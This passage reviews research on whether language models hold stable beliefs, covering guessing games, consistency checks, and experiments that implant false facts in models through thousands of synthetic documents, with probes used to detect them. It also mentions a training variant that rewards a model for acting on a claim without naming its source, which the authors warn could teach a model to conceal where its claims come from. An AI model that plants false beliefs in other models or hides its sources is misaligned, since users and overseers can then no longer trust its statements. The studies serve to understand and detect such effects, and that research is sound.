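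The team also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. The risk a model states for a patient should equal the average of the risks it would state after learning one more fact, such as a test result, weighted by how likely it considers each possible result. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. A consistency check on a model's probabilities is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the model acts on them.

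### Keeping a secret

Unlike the medical decisions, which depended on evidence in the prompt, guessing games test whether a model can act on something that appears nowhere in the text. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the choice by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model for its choice in the copy, so that this question could not influence the game.

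The table shows how often the reported target changed from one turn to the next, and how often a judging model found contradictions among the yes/no answers.

| Model | Turns with a new number | Number games with contradictions | Turns with a new thing | Thing games with contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
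| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

These models changed their target at least once in 95 to 100% of games, depending on the model and the type of game. Yet GPT-4o never contradicted itself, even in the number games, where its target changed on 43% of turns. Its answers could be consistent without a fixed target because more than one target fit what it had already said. When DeepSeek reasoned before each answer, it contradicted itself in 29% of number games instead of 81%, but its target still changed on 54% of turns.

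Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its reported target steady, which reduced changes in that target from 37% to 14% of turns. The model still contradicted itself in every game, so it had learned to name the same target more often without using that target to answer the questions.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a simpler game. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model picks one number before it hears the question, its probabilities of saying "yes" to each of the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 models the total was below 0.05, because they said "no" to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.09. But its total was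 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the good result was probably an accident.

The most likely cause is a lack of memory. According to *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), standard chat software discards a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so the model receives only the visible conversation. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman and the letters revealed so far fit both "cat" and "car". If the player guesses "t", the model should accept it if it chose "cat" and reject it if it chose "car". But the visible text is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to accept the letter whichever word it chose, and cannot be reliably right for both.

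The argument assumes that the visible text doesn't determine the model's choice of word. A model that always chose "cat" after the same opening could work out the word again on every turn. Otherwise, the model has to store the word somewhere outside the visible text. Baldelli and colleagues restored models' consistency by giving them a private memory that lasted between turns.

The guessing games therefore provide little evidence about whether models have beliefs about the world, because a model can use what it has learned about the capital of France on every turn but may lose a number it has just picked by the next one. The games do show that when these models said they had thought of a number, their later answers were usually not based on any fixed number.

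### False facts implanted by training

Researchers can test for belief more directly by giving a model a new false belief and tracing its effects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one fact at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each false fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The team trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the fact in a persuasive prompt and with directly editing the model's stored associations.

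The team tested generality without asking the model about the fact itself. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens would wear out sooner, so the false temperature should affect the budget too.

To test whether the model would abandon the implanted fact when challenged, the team told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

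The team tested the model's internal representations with two kinds of probe. Ordinary truth probes, trained on unrelated general knowledge, classified the implanted claims as true or false. The team then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to look for any single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Affected tasks and estimates | Withstood challenges | Looked true to ordinary probes | Escaped the stricter probes |
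|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | Usually | All |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Usually | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | Usually | None |
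| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Less often | Less often | None |

The success with recent events is the weakest evidence, because the original model already found many of those claims plausible. Success with the plausible earlier events is better evidence, because the training had to override what the model had learned. For the least plausible facts, the model could rely on the new belief in one task and reject it in another. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

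Models that had only read the false fact in a prompt also used it widely in tasks and estimates, and ordinary probes classified it as true. But these models often abandoned the fact when challenged. A researcher who looked only at the oven code might have concluded that stating the fact in a prompt works as well as training the model on it.

The stricter probes don't establish whether the model doubts the facts they flagged. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and that the training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have detected an effect of how the model learned the fact, rather than doubt about it.

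### When a role or an instruction guides the action

A role can guide a model's actions without the model believing what the role implies, just as an actor playing a doctor may check a pulse without believing that anyone is ill. When Slocum and colleagues told Llama to pretend that a false fact was true, it gave matching answers to open and multiple-choice questions. It was much worse at maintaining those answers when also told to scrutinise its reasoning.

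In a further experiment, the team trained a model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the false facts as true. The team also tried starting each training document with a warning that it was fake and meant to make models believe something false, but this made little difference except for the most obvious falsehoods. The model apparently learned the false facts as part of a role from the conversations, but as information from the documents. Checking whether a model still treats a claim as true after the role ends is therefore a useful test here too, though it may be less reliable after deep training in a character.

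Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe its prompt rather than only follow it. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag. In one test, the tag contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user asked for an itinerary for the Canadian capital suited to its climate and altitude.

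The original model often went along with claims in its prompt but nearly always named the prompt as its source. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts in the prompt without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, it used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately. But it abandoned a claim more easily than those models did when a user insisted twice that the claim was wrong.

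Behaviour alone cannot show whether such a model believes the claim or has learned to go along with it without objecting. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a method that translates activations from the middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false claim in the tag. In the trained model, they appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts.

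This is some evidence against silent disbelief, but the absence of those words doesn't show that the model would act on the claim in every setting. The researchers also trained a version that earned a reward only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag. They warn that this could teach a model to stop naming its source without strengthening its belief in the claim. Testing whether a model acts on a claim is therefore much less informative after training has rewarded the model for doing so.

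### When a believer fails to act

A model can hold a belief and still fail a test of whether it uses that belief, because it reasons poorly. Similarly, Maria might sincerely believe that the last bus leaves at ten and still book the late film, because she hasn't worked out when the film ends. In another of their games, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o got through only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself.

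The researchers then told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties. It no longer had to remember a secret or know any facts, but it got through only 27.5% of games. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was keeping track of the object. But most games failed even when the object was in the prompt, which suggests the model also made mistakes in reading or reasoning. Even rare mistakes can make most games fail, because a model that answers 99.5% of questions correctly has only about a 29% chance of answering 250 in a row without a mistake.

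A model may also have a belief but translate it badly into a choice. Smolin and Wilder phrased the same decision rule in three ways. They told models to act if an event's probability was above one third, told them that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered them a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. For anyone who cares only about the average result, all three mean acting whenever the probability is above one third.

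The strongest model largely used the same cut-off in all three versions. Weaker models often took the bet only at better odds, but in each version they were still more likely to act when the number that summarised their belief was higher. So a model that states a probability of 60% and then turns down the bet may still have a belief about the event. It may have misapplied the rule or be avoiding risk.

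A researcher can try to separate weak reasoning from a missing belief by adding the claim to the prompt. If a model plans a late film without being told about the buses, the researcher can tell it that the last bus leaves at ten and ask for the plan again. If the model still chooses the late film, it probably can't work out what follows from the timetable, and its first plan is weak evidence of what it believed. If it now chooses the early showing, it can draw the inference, so the first failure is better evidence that it lacked the belief. Even then, the added sentence may only have prompted the model to use something it had already learned.
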